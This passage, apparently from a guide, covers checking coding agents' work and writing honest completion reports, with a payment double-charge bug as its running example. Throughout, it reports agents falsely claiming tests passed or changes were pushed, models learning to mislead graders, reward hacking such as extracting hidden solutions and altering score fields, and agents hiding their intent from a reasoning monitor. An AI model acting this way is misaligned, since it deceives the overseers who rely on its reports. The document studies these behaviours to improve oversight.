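Such a test fails when somebody later fixes the fault, and that person has to work out whether the test or the fix is wrong. In the study, 83% to 91% of these tests still protected their fault after several later changes to the project.

The experiment was harsh in that the model saw only the code before and after the change, and kept revising each test until it passed. The engineer's agent has her conditions to work from. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) uses this kind of information to avoid the problem. The model fills in a test's expected result from a written description of the task, without seeing the faulty code. The self-check prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) similarly tells the agent to assume that its fix is wrong, and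 to derive the correct result from the reported issue before looking at what the fix produces. For the payment bug, the agent would write down "one order, one charge" before running anything.

Even so, some tests are hard to write. In *WitnessGym* (2026), agents had to build tests that expose a known type of bug. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded 80% of the time when little code had to run before the bug appeared, and 52% when a lot did. The payment bug is the harder kind, because it appears only after an order, a slow response and a retry. But *REAgent* (2026) found that even tests with a fair number of errors substantially improved agents' fixes.

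### Checking what the engineer will actually receive

A passing test proves little if the agent has edited the code since. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore counts an agent's claim to have checked its work as supported only if, after its last change, the agent ran a relevant check on the files it handed over. By this standard, agents made unsupported claims in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) in one arm of the experiment and 32 of 510 (about 6%) in the other. These counts are approximate because the reviewer was an AI assistant and was not blinded.

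The agent can also be working on the wrong copy of the project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that once gave several agents the wrong starting version of a project. Each could have done good work, with passing tests, on code nobody was using. The remedy is to inspect the project itself to see which version is there, which files changed, and whether the change is in the copy the team will release.

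To check the payment fix, the agent should count the charges in the simulated provider's records, because a customer's screen may show "order complete" once while the records contain two charges. It should then confirm that the version it tested is the version it is handing over. Both checks take seconds and require very little judgement, so there is rarely a good reason to skip them.

Anthropic took the same approach to whole applications. Its evaluator agent clicked through the running program as a user would and checked what the program stored in its database. The music program looked impressive, but the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The evaluator was less useful for judging musical taste, since Claude can't hear.

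### A fresh instance or a different model

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to open a new conversation with the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness of code patches, either straight after writing them or in a new conversation where the user supplied the patch. They measured how often a correct patch got a higher rating than an incorrect one. This happened 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the model rated the patch in answer to a follow-up question, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

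The leniency was greatest for wrong patches, where it does the most harm. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. Telling the model "you wrote this" in a new conversation made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the conversation itself. The experiments used short exchanges and models from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for a six-hour session. But starting a new conversation takes so little effort that the engineer might as well use one for the check.

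Models can also favour their own output when they compare it with others'. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when the judge had a list of specific criteria, and found that it was stronger when the judge recognised the work as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. That objection doesn't apply to Khullar and colleagues' result, because they compared ratings of the same patch.

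Some leniency remains even when a separate agent checks the work. Anthropic's engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in design, and that a separate evaluator still tended to be generous. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before it was reasonably strict. That was still much easier than making the building agent critical of its own work.

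This is one engineer's experience, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports similar habits in an evaluator built on the model Qwen-Plus. The evaluator often read the code without running it. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or explained away a failing test. More detailed instructions helped at first but then made it worse.

A separate checker is especially useful against cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), asking coding agents whether they had really solved the problem reduced cheating for every model tested, but most still cheated. Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheating. They also rejected some honest solutions, and most accepted more cheating when they could see that the code had passed its tests. So if the engineer wants a second model to review the payment fix, she should give that model the code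 and her conditions without mentioning that all tests passed.

Having a different developer's model do the checking may help further. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models check answers to maths, logic and knowledge questions. The gain from checking was the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share that were right before checking. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of another model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Many reasoning models already check as they go (Qwen3 models used phrases like "let me check" in 96% of their answers), which may be why another round of self-checking added so little.

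### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose an agent gets 70% of its jobs right. Its check passes 95% of the right results but also 40% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 jobs, this gives:

| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Work is wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The engineer sees a pass and wants to know the chance that the work is right. Bayes' rule gives it by dividing the right results that pass by all the results that pass:

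P(right | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.665 / 0.785 ≈ 85%.

The pass has raised her confidence from 70% to 85%, a gain of 15 points as Lu and colleagues define it. But the check didn't correct any results, so the 120 wrong ones that passed are still wrong, and she now has more reason to trust them.

Now suppose a second check has the same rates, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Of the 665 right results, it passes about 632. Of the 120 wrong ones, it passes 48. The chance that work passing both checks is right is then

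632 / (632 + 48) ≈ 93%.

But if the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 785 results. The chance that a passed result is correct stays at 85%, although the engineer will probably feel more confident after seeing two passes. Real checks usually fall between these two cases. If the second check passed 70% rather than 40% of the wrong results that the first had passed, the chance would be 632 in 716, or about 88%.

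Models from different companies may make less independent errors than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to agree on the same wrong answer, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. These models are old, and forecasting differs from programming, where a model can run the code. Still, favourable opinions from three companies' models are much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. Agreement is even weaker evidence when agents share a history. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes three agents whose agreement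 added no evidence because they all descended from the same failed attempt.

It is often better to make a check stricter than to add another. If the first check let through only 10% of wrong results instead of 40%, a single pass would raise the chance of being right to 665 in 695, or 96%, which is higher than after two independent passes of the weaker check. For the payment fix, adding a slow provider and the mobile app to the existing test is likely to help more than asking a third model to read the code.

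### What checking costs

Agents often keep working long after they have solved the problem. In the main settings of *Termination Lag* (2026), a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct patch, mostly for verification and exploration. Not all of this work is wasted, because the agent didn't know that the patch was correct, but some of it achieves very little. When Chen and colleagues asked for test files, GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output but solved no more tasks. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% less text but solved 13 fewer tasks.

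Further checking can also spoil work that was already right. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at changes that agents made after a stopping rule based on the project's tests would have ended the run. In the SWE-agent harness, these late changes repaired more patches than they broke, with a net gain of about 8 repairs for every 100 changes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they broke more than they repaired, and stopping as soon as the tests passed would have raised its success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

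As an agent improves, a larger share of its failed checks are false alarms. In the example, 35 of the 215 failed checks, or 16%, were on work that was right. If the agent were right 95% of the time and the check stayed the same, about 61% of failed checks would be false alarms. An agent that rewrites its code after every failed check would then mostly be rewriting correct code. Shinn and colleagues found a similar rate on MBPP, where the code was right 59% of the time when the agent's own tests failed.

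The agent should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to investigate before it changes anything. If a reviewing model flags a problem with the payment fix, the agent can try to trigger a second charge. If it can't, it should keep the fix and mention the flagged problem in its report. It should also save the version that passed so it can return to it if a later edit makes things worse.

### How much checking a task deserves

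Under the earlier rule, a check is worth running if the chance of an error, times the chance of finding it, times the time lost by missing it, exceeds the time the check takes. With several checks, those chances must apply to the errors left after the previous checks. Suppose a missed error in the payment fix would waste ten hours. If the chance of an error is about 15% after one pass, and an independent second check would find 60% of those errors, the second check is worth up to 55 minutes. A third such check would be worth up to 25 minutes. A check that would miss the same errors as the first is worth no time, even if a missed error would waste a thousand hours.

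Few people will do this arithmetic for each task. A simpler rule is to base the checking on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Run one cheap check. Example: correcting a spelling in the website's footer | Compare the work with the request in a new conversation before acting. Example: sending a notice to five colleagues |
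| Serious harm | Write tests from the requirement, inspect the final state, and get a review in a new conversation before release. Example: the payment fix | Do all of that before acting, add a check that works from the original records, and get a person's approval. Example: refunding customers |

For refunds, the additional check could be a short script that lists double charges from the provider's records without using the agent's list. If the two lists differ, no refunds go out until someone finds out why. The agent can also make mistakes easier to recover from by sending five refunds first and confirming that the right amounts reached the right customers before sending the rest.

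The engineer should adjust the rule for what the agent already does well. Anthropic's engineer found that the separate evaluator was worth using on tasks at the edge of the building agent's ability, but became unnecessary when a newer model could do a task reliably alone. An agent that has fixed thirty similar payment bugs without a mistake may need only the tests and the look at the final state. If it has never worked with this provider before, or if someone has just switched it to a new model, the review in a new conversation is worth the few extra minutes.

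## What the agent's completion report should say

By the end of the payment job, the agent may have tested its fix against every condition and had it reviewed in a new conversation. The engineer was working on something else and saw none of this, so she will learn about it from the completion report, the agent's final account of what it did, what it checked, what failed and what it is unsure of.

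Completion reports cover very little of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of more than 5,000 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of what the agent had done. A report of every action would be as long as the log, so some omission is reasonable, but the choice of what to mention is important.

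### Seven parts, in order

1. Status against each completion criterion: "met", "not met" or "not tested", with anything other than "met" at the top.
2. Actions taken, meaning changes that will outlast the job, such as edited files and sent messages. Files that the agent only read can stay in the log.
3. Checks run, with their output and the version of the work they ran on.
4. Checks not run, and why.
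5. Departures from instructions, including ones that seem harmless.
6. Known defects, including those that the agent found and left alone.
7. Confidence that the work is right, with the main reason for doubt.

Without the status "not tested", the agent would have to call an untested condition either a success or a failure.

In the second and third parts, the agent needs to state where the work is and which version it checked. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done", although the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In another of their cases, an agent reported after a fix that the live system was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version.

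Checks that the agent did not run are the easiest part of the report to forget, because they leave no entry in the log, and the part where readers are most likely to assume too much. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the builders fitted their work to the cases they could see and often failed on the rest. A list of the cases a builder had tried would at least have shown its user how limited the testing was.

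### A poor report and a good one

Here is a poor report on the payment job:

> I've fixed the double-charge bug! Both payment attempts now use the same order number, so customers will no longer be charged twice. I also made the retry code more robust, and all tests pass. The change is ready for release.

A good report on exactly the same work might read:

> The work is partly done. I recommend not releasing it until someone has tested the mobile app.
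>
> - Not tested: (b) one order on the mobile app makes one charge.
> - Met: (a) one order on the website makes one charge. The old code made two charges and the new code made one (log, lines 212–240).
> - Met on the website: (c) two separate orders make two charges (log, lines 241–255).
>
> Both payment attempts now carry the same order number, on the website and in the app's own copy of the retry code. I edited three files and released nothing.
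>
> I tested the version I'm handing over with a simulated slow provider, which gave the results above. I also ran the whole test suite, with 319 passes and 1 failure. The failing test expects a second charge after a slow response, which contradicts (a). I left it unchanged so that you can decide whether to remove it.
>
> I ran no checks on the app, because building it needs a signing key I don't have. I also didn't use the provider's test server, because I don't have the password.
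>
> You asked me to change only the payment code, but I also raised a time limit in the shared test settings from 5 seconds to 30 so that the simulated provider could respond slowly.
>
> While the provider is slow, the website still shows customers a message that the payment failed, even if it then succeeds. The old code had the same defect.
>
> I'm about 85% confident that website customers will no longer pay twice. My simulated provider ignores a repeated order number. According to its documentation, the real provider does the same, but I haven't seen it happen.

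The poor report is friendlier and quicker to read, and it correctly says that the attempts share an order number. But "All tests pass" is false, "Ready for release" doesn't account for the app, and nobody could check "more robust". If the engineer reads only the first line of each report, she will release the change after reading the poor one and hold it back after reading the good one.

Some real reports resemble the poor one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only text searches through the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes, but its log ended with a status check and contained no push. The researchers also used a model to judge such claims, but it was too lenient and agreed poorly with their own manual labels, so they draw no conclusion about how common these cases are.

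### What the agent saw and what it concluded

The report should separate what the agent saw, that the new code made one charge, from its conclusion that customers will no longer pay twice. That conclusion depends on the real payment provider behaving like the simulated one. The engineer may know something about the provider that the agent doesn't, but she can use it only if the report makes this distinction.

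In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent was working on a program that played no sound. A delegated assessment had suggested that one audio stream might not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the stream "doesn't carry audio data", although nobody had tested this. Someone who trusted the report could have spent an afternoon repairing the wrong component.

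A more ordinary problem is a check that covers less than its result suggests. An agent tested a plugin against a simulated service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the program would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately and it hung. If the agent had written "it starts with the simulated service, and I haven't tried the real one", the user would have known it might still hang.

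Agents don't need to label every conclusion. Yang and colleagues accepted an agent's statement that an installation command had created a lock file (a record of the exact package versions installed), though the agent never looked for the file. The command had finished successfully in a folder that had no lock file, and it normally creates one in that situation. A useful rule is to label a conclusion if it could reasonably be wrong and the engineer would act differently if it were.

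The agent should also write its report from the log rather than from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions implied by each report with the stated plan and with the log. The reports matched the log when agents had followed their plans, but the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled those plans. The comparison used broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't prove that the reports were false. But an agent that planned to test the app, ran out of time and then summarised its plan would wrongly tell the engineer that it had tested the app.

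### What "85%" should mean

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual success, so that work it reports as 80% likely to be right is right 80% of the time. One job can't show this. The engineer needs a record of many jobs, such as this invented one:

| Stated confidence | Jobs | Succeeded | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
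| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Average 82% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

This agent is overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. Its 95% and 80% estimates are each 15 points too high, while its 60% estimates are accurate.

The Brier score puts the quality of such estimates into one number. For each job, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* jobs:

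Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. In the 95% group, each success adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each failure adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so 32 successes and 8 failures add 7.30. The 80% group adds 10.00 and the 60% group 4.80. The total is 22.10, and dividing by 100 jobs gives a score of 0.221.

If the agent had stated 70% for every job, it would have scored slightly better, at 0.210. Its estimates would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which jobs to check. Good estimates therefore also need discrimination, which means they are higher for jobs that succeed than for jobs that fail. The estimates in the table show some discrimination. If the engineer reads the agent's 95% as 80% and its 80% as 65%, the score improves to 0.203.

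### How well agents predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most models' predictions were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

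The models remained overconfident even after failing. Barkan and colleagues offered them nine coding contracts in a row, choosing tasks so that a model could solve about half. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. After eight contracts, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

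The experiment closest to an agent's report used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Ten models worked on the issues with up to 70 tool calls each, and stated their confidence after every call and again after submitting. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on issues that they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on the ones they failed. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

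In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate instance of the same model do the estimating. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change about 107 lines of code on average. The estimating agent could read the project but not run it. It saw the task alone, part of the working agent's record, or the finished patch. In another version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

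| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every figure except Claude's estimate late in the work is too high. The errors were also mostly overestimates. On failed tasks, 62% of estimates were at 70% or more, while only 11% of estimates on successful tasks were below 30%.

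The estimates made after the work separated good patches from bad ones no better than those made before it, and perhaps slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the models. In one task, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed. This example suggests a simple precaution of having the agent write down the main risk before it starts and requiring it to report whether and how that risk was resolved.

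Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell midway through the work on 71% of tasks for GPT and 97% for Claude, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw it rise for the Sonnet models. One possible reason is that Barkan's agents judged their own work as they went, while Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh instance read work it hadn't done, though the models and tasks differed too. The drop in confidence didn't help much in telling successes from failures, because it was about as large for both.

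These models are about a year old or more, and current agents succeed far more often, so the same estimates would look better calibrated now even if agents still couldn't tell which jobs had gone wrong. Developers can train models to estimate better, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including one that rewards a good Brier score, dealt with single answers, not long tasks.

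### Whether looking for bugs improves the estimate

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the Brier score for finished work improved from 0.40 to 0.31 for GPT, from 0.65 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.36 to 0.26 for Claude. All three scores are still worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by answering 50% every time.

The search for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 points on bad ones, so it didn't make GPT any better at spotting failures. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates against known results reduced the average calibration gap to about 1 point, compared with 30 points after the bug search. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude), which suggests that these models detected real problems. With only 100 tasks, however, neither difference was statistically significant.

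The bug search cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, but the defects it finds may be more useful than the new percentage. In one case, an ordinary review put the chance of success at 85% for a patch that added a field to a search. The review that looked for bugs found that a later step dropped the field from the results, so it put the chance at 25%. The patch failed. An engineer can do much more with a description of the defect than with "25%", so the report should list the defect and base the percentage on it.

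### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Current models also differ widely in how readily they admit that they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed, instead of admitting that it didn't know, on the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

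| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so out of every 100 it missed 42 and gave a wrong answer to about 5 of those 42. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model and the highest hallucination rate in the table. These figures aren't comparable with those from before October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set.

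It would be a mistake to use this test to choose an agent for honest reporting. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test consists of 3,000 factual questions that models answer without tools, so a model that lacks a fact has only its memory to rely on. An agent that reports on its own work can check the log, and a false "all tests pass" usually means that it didn't look or that it ignored what was there. A model could do very well at answering from memory and badly at reporting on its work, or the reverse.

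The rate does matter for anything in a report that the agent recalled rather than checked. If the agent writes that the payment provider stores order numbers for 24 hours, the engineer needs to know whether it read that in the documentation this morning or recalled it. SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, part of Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, tests something closer to reporting. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower on it than its predecessor, and the firm found the new model more likely to omit key facts from its responses.

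### Long reports, hedges and blame

The good report on the payment job is several times as long as the poor one, and a busy engineer may not finish reading it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two studies that support this worry. In one, seventeen developers said in interviews that they oversee agents by spot-checking and rules of thumb instead of full review. In the other, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

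A long report can also shift blame from the agent to the engineer. If the agent writes "edge cases may remain, and thorough testing is recommended before release", the engineer doesn't learn which cases to test. But if customers pay twice again, someone can cite that sentence to blame her for not testing enough.

The agent can put problems first in its completion report, so that a reader who stops after two lines has still seen them. Routine successes can share a line. For each doubt, the agent should name the condition it affects and what would settle it, as in "not tested on the app, because I don't have the signing key". If the agent can't do that, it should probably leave the doubt out.

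A warning also shouldn't change the status of the work. An untested condition stays "not tested" however frankly the agent discusses it, and mentioning a defect late in the report doesn't mean the engineer has accepted it.

Links to the log let the engineer check a claim in seconds instead of searching for the evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes. The claim "I edited the retry code" can link to the edit, but "The double charge is gone" has to link to the test that showed it, not just to the edit. They suggest that software could mark any outcome claim that lacks such a test.

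Links also carry a risk, because they look reassuring even to readers who don't open them. In another study that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, an interface built to help people find errors in agents' work raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Three links on the most important claims are probably better than thirty links.

### When to report before the end

The agent should report some problems immediately instead of saving them for the completion report. Suppose it discovers an hour into the job that the app is double-charging ten customers every hour. If it waits another three hours to tell the engineer, who could switch off the retry in a minute, thirty more customers will have paid twice.

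The agent should interrupt the engineer when:

- it is about to do something that is hard to undo, such as sending refunds;
- it needs a password, a permission or a decision;
- two of her conditions contradict each other;
- it has found harm that is still going on, or has caused some;
- the job has turned out to be much bigger than she could have expected.

The message should be short and state what happened, what the agent needs and what it will do if nobody answers: "I don't have a password for the provider's test server. Until you send one, I'll continue with a simulated provider." If the next step is a refund, the agent has to wait for an answer.

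These triggers are all events. A trigger based on low confidence, such as calling for help whenever the agent's estimate of success falls below 50%, would be unreliable. Three-quarters of the way through the tasks that Kaddour and colleagues studied, it would have interrupted most of Claude's work, including work that succeeded. With the agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026), it would have let many failing jobs continue. Halfway through their tasks, those agents were on average 77% confident, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. Their average confidence at the end was 65%, which was still far too high.

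Notes written during the work need the same care as the final report, because other agents and people may build on them. In Yang and colleagues' study, one agent added four items to a list of six and recorded the total as fourteen. The user happened to notice, and the agent then had to correct the project's status file as well as its own message. The correction went through a pull request before it reached the main copy of the project. If the agent finds a mistake in something it reported earlier, it should put the correction near the top of the completion report, since the engineer may already have acted on the mistake.

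## Scoring and training agents so that honest reports pay

A report that opens with "not tested: one order on the mobile app" is useful to the engineer, but a grader may score it lower than "all tests pass". This matters because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common. A false completion claim is one of the easiest forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the work.

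### How training can teach an agent to claim success

A grader, whether a person or another model, can read a report in seconds but may need an hour to check the work behind it, so it will judge some work mainly by the report. An agent that couldn't finish a task can therefore score better by reporting it as done than by admitting the failure, because the grader may not look closely enough to notice.

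Training can have this effect even if no agent ever fools a grader. On easy tasks, an agent that claims to have finished usually has, so it gets the same reward whether it learns to finish or learns to say it has finished. The difference shows only later, on long or tedious work. Smyth and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the misleading file reviews they describe, but they didn't test it.

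The best-known early experiment appears in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve. The researchers trained one small model to write programs and another to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers. People then judged the results under time limits. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, judges wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the programming model for passing the two simplest tests.

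After training, the judges' approval rate for programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, although hardly any more of the programs were correct. The judges accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judge wrote. For the question-answering model, judges accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, partly because the model had become better at inventing convincing evidence.

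When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the wrong output misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward had caused the problem. The models were tiny by current standards, but an engineer who accepts the fix to the shop after placing one order and seeing one charge has checked about as thoroughly as those judges did.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the same problem in much larger models, which may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks it couldn't finish, for example because it had no network access, and rewarded it for admitting this. In a coding test, 17% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. In a test with a broken browsing tool, the rates were 11% and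 61%.

The improvement didn't extend to every kind of work. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after OpenAI introduced this training, yet they misled the user in more than nine out of ten incomplete file reviews. This may be because those agents had no broken tool to report, only work they had skipped.

Other recent evidence is more about cheating than reporting. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a simulated grading system in which models learned to alter a score field instead of solving the task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the model exploited bugs in METR's tests, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours,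 depending on how METR treated the cheating.

Reward hacking may also affect behaviour outside the tasks where a model learned it. Smyth and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks then misbehaved more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-style tests, but not when the models worked as agents.

### When admitting failure pays

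Suppose the payment agent has made its change and can report either "done" or "I couldn't get this working". Its expected reward depends on five quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the work is right;
- *r*, the reward for a claim of success that the grader accepts;
- *d*, the chance that the grader catches a false claim;
- *c*, the penalty for a false claim that the grader catches;
- *h*, the reward for admitting that the work is incomplete.

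If the work is right, claiming success earns *r*. If the work is wrong, the claim still earns *r* when the grader misses the error, and costs *c* when the grader catches it. On average, the claim earns

*qr* + (1 − *q*)[(1 − *d*)*r* − *dc*] = *r* − (1 − *q*)*d*(*r* + *c*).

An admission earns *h*. It therefore pays better than the claim when

(1 − *q*)*d*(*r* + *c*) > *r* − *h*.

The left side is what the agent can expect to lose by making a false claim, and the right side is what it gives up by admitting failure.

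Pass-or-fail grading sets both *h* and *c* to zero. The condition then becomes (1 − *q*)*d* > 1, which is impossible because neither factor can exceed 1. Admission therefore never raises the agent's score, no matter how bad the work is or how good the grader is.

With *r* = 1, *h* = 0.3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the condition becomes 1 − *q* > 0.7, so admission gives a higher expected score when *q* is below 0.3. An agent with a 40% chance of being right would do better to claim success, because the claim scores 0.4 on average and the admission scores 0.3. Changing one quantity at a time moves this limit a long way.

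| Scoring | Admission pays when *q* is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.30 |
| The grader catches 90% of false claims | 0.61 |
| The penalty is 3 | 0.65 |
| An admission earns 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The grader catches only 20% of false claims | Never |

Raising the penalty requires no extra checking, but an agent can avoid the penalty by hiding its cheating better, which lowers *d*. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the agents' written reasoning and the reward depended partly on what the monitor found. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

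### When honesty pays too well

A large *h* can reward giving up. Suppose the agent would have a 90% chance of fixing the payment bug if it tried. With the original values, working and claiming success earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.3 for immediately admitting that the bug isn't fixed. If *h* were 0.8, working would add only 0.1, and even a small penalty for using time or computing power could make it better for the agent not to start, leaving the engineer with an honest report and an unfixed bug.

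So *h* should stay well below *r*, and it should depend on what the agent delivers. An agent that fixed the website and accurately reported that it couldn't build the app should get a higher *h* than one that wrote "blocked" after two minutes.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured both dangers by training small models. In one task, a model had to judge whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward because the grader didn't check it, so a model could bluff by calling a buggy program correct. The answer "buggy" earned a larger reward, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Before training, about 70% of the models' attempts to prove a bug succeeded. Trying to prove a bug should beat bluffing if the larger reward, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the fixed reward.

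The prediction held up well across seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school maths. No model ended up bluffing if honest attempts had earned more reward on average at the start. But when honest attempts earned three times as much reward as the bluff, two models began to call correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they recognised fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. When honest attempts earned twice as much as the bluff, the shares after training were 79% and 78%.

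In the maths set-up, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer carried a penalty. At first, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. With a penalty of roughly 9, it learned to answer no more than 3% of the problems. Saying "I don't know" to problems it could mostly solve is also a false report, and the model learned to do so because the penalty for errors was too large.

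Bottman and Oblomkov also show why the reward should depend on a real check. On the logic puzzles, they compared a checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the checker's initial average rate. At first, the reward was slightly too low for honesty to score better than bluffing. All four models under the lottery ended up bluffing. The four under the checker also bluffed for a time, but their attempts improved until honesty scored better, and they recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts. The bluffing models still represented the truth internally, since a simple classifier could use their activations to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

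### Charging for wrong answers

Benchmarks influence which models developers build and release, so the way benchmarks are scored matters even where it isn't part of training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only help a model's score.

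Their alternative is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and tell the model about it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the chance of being right is *q*, an answer earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*.

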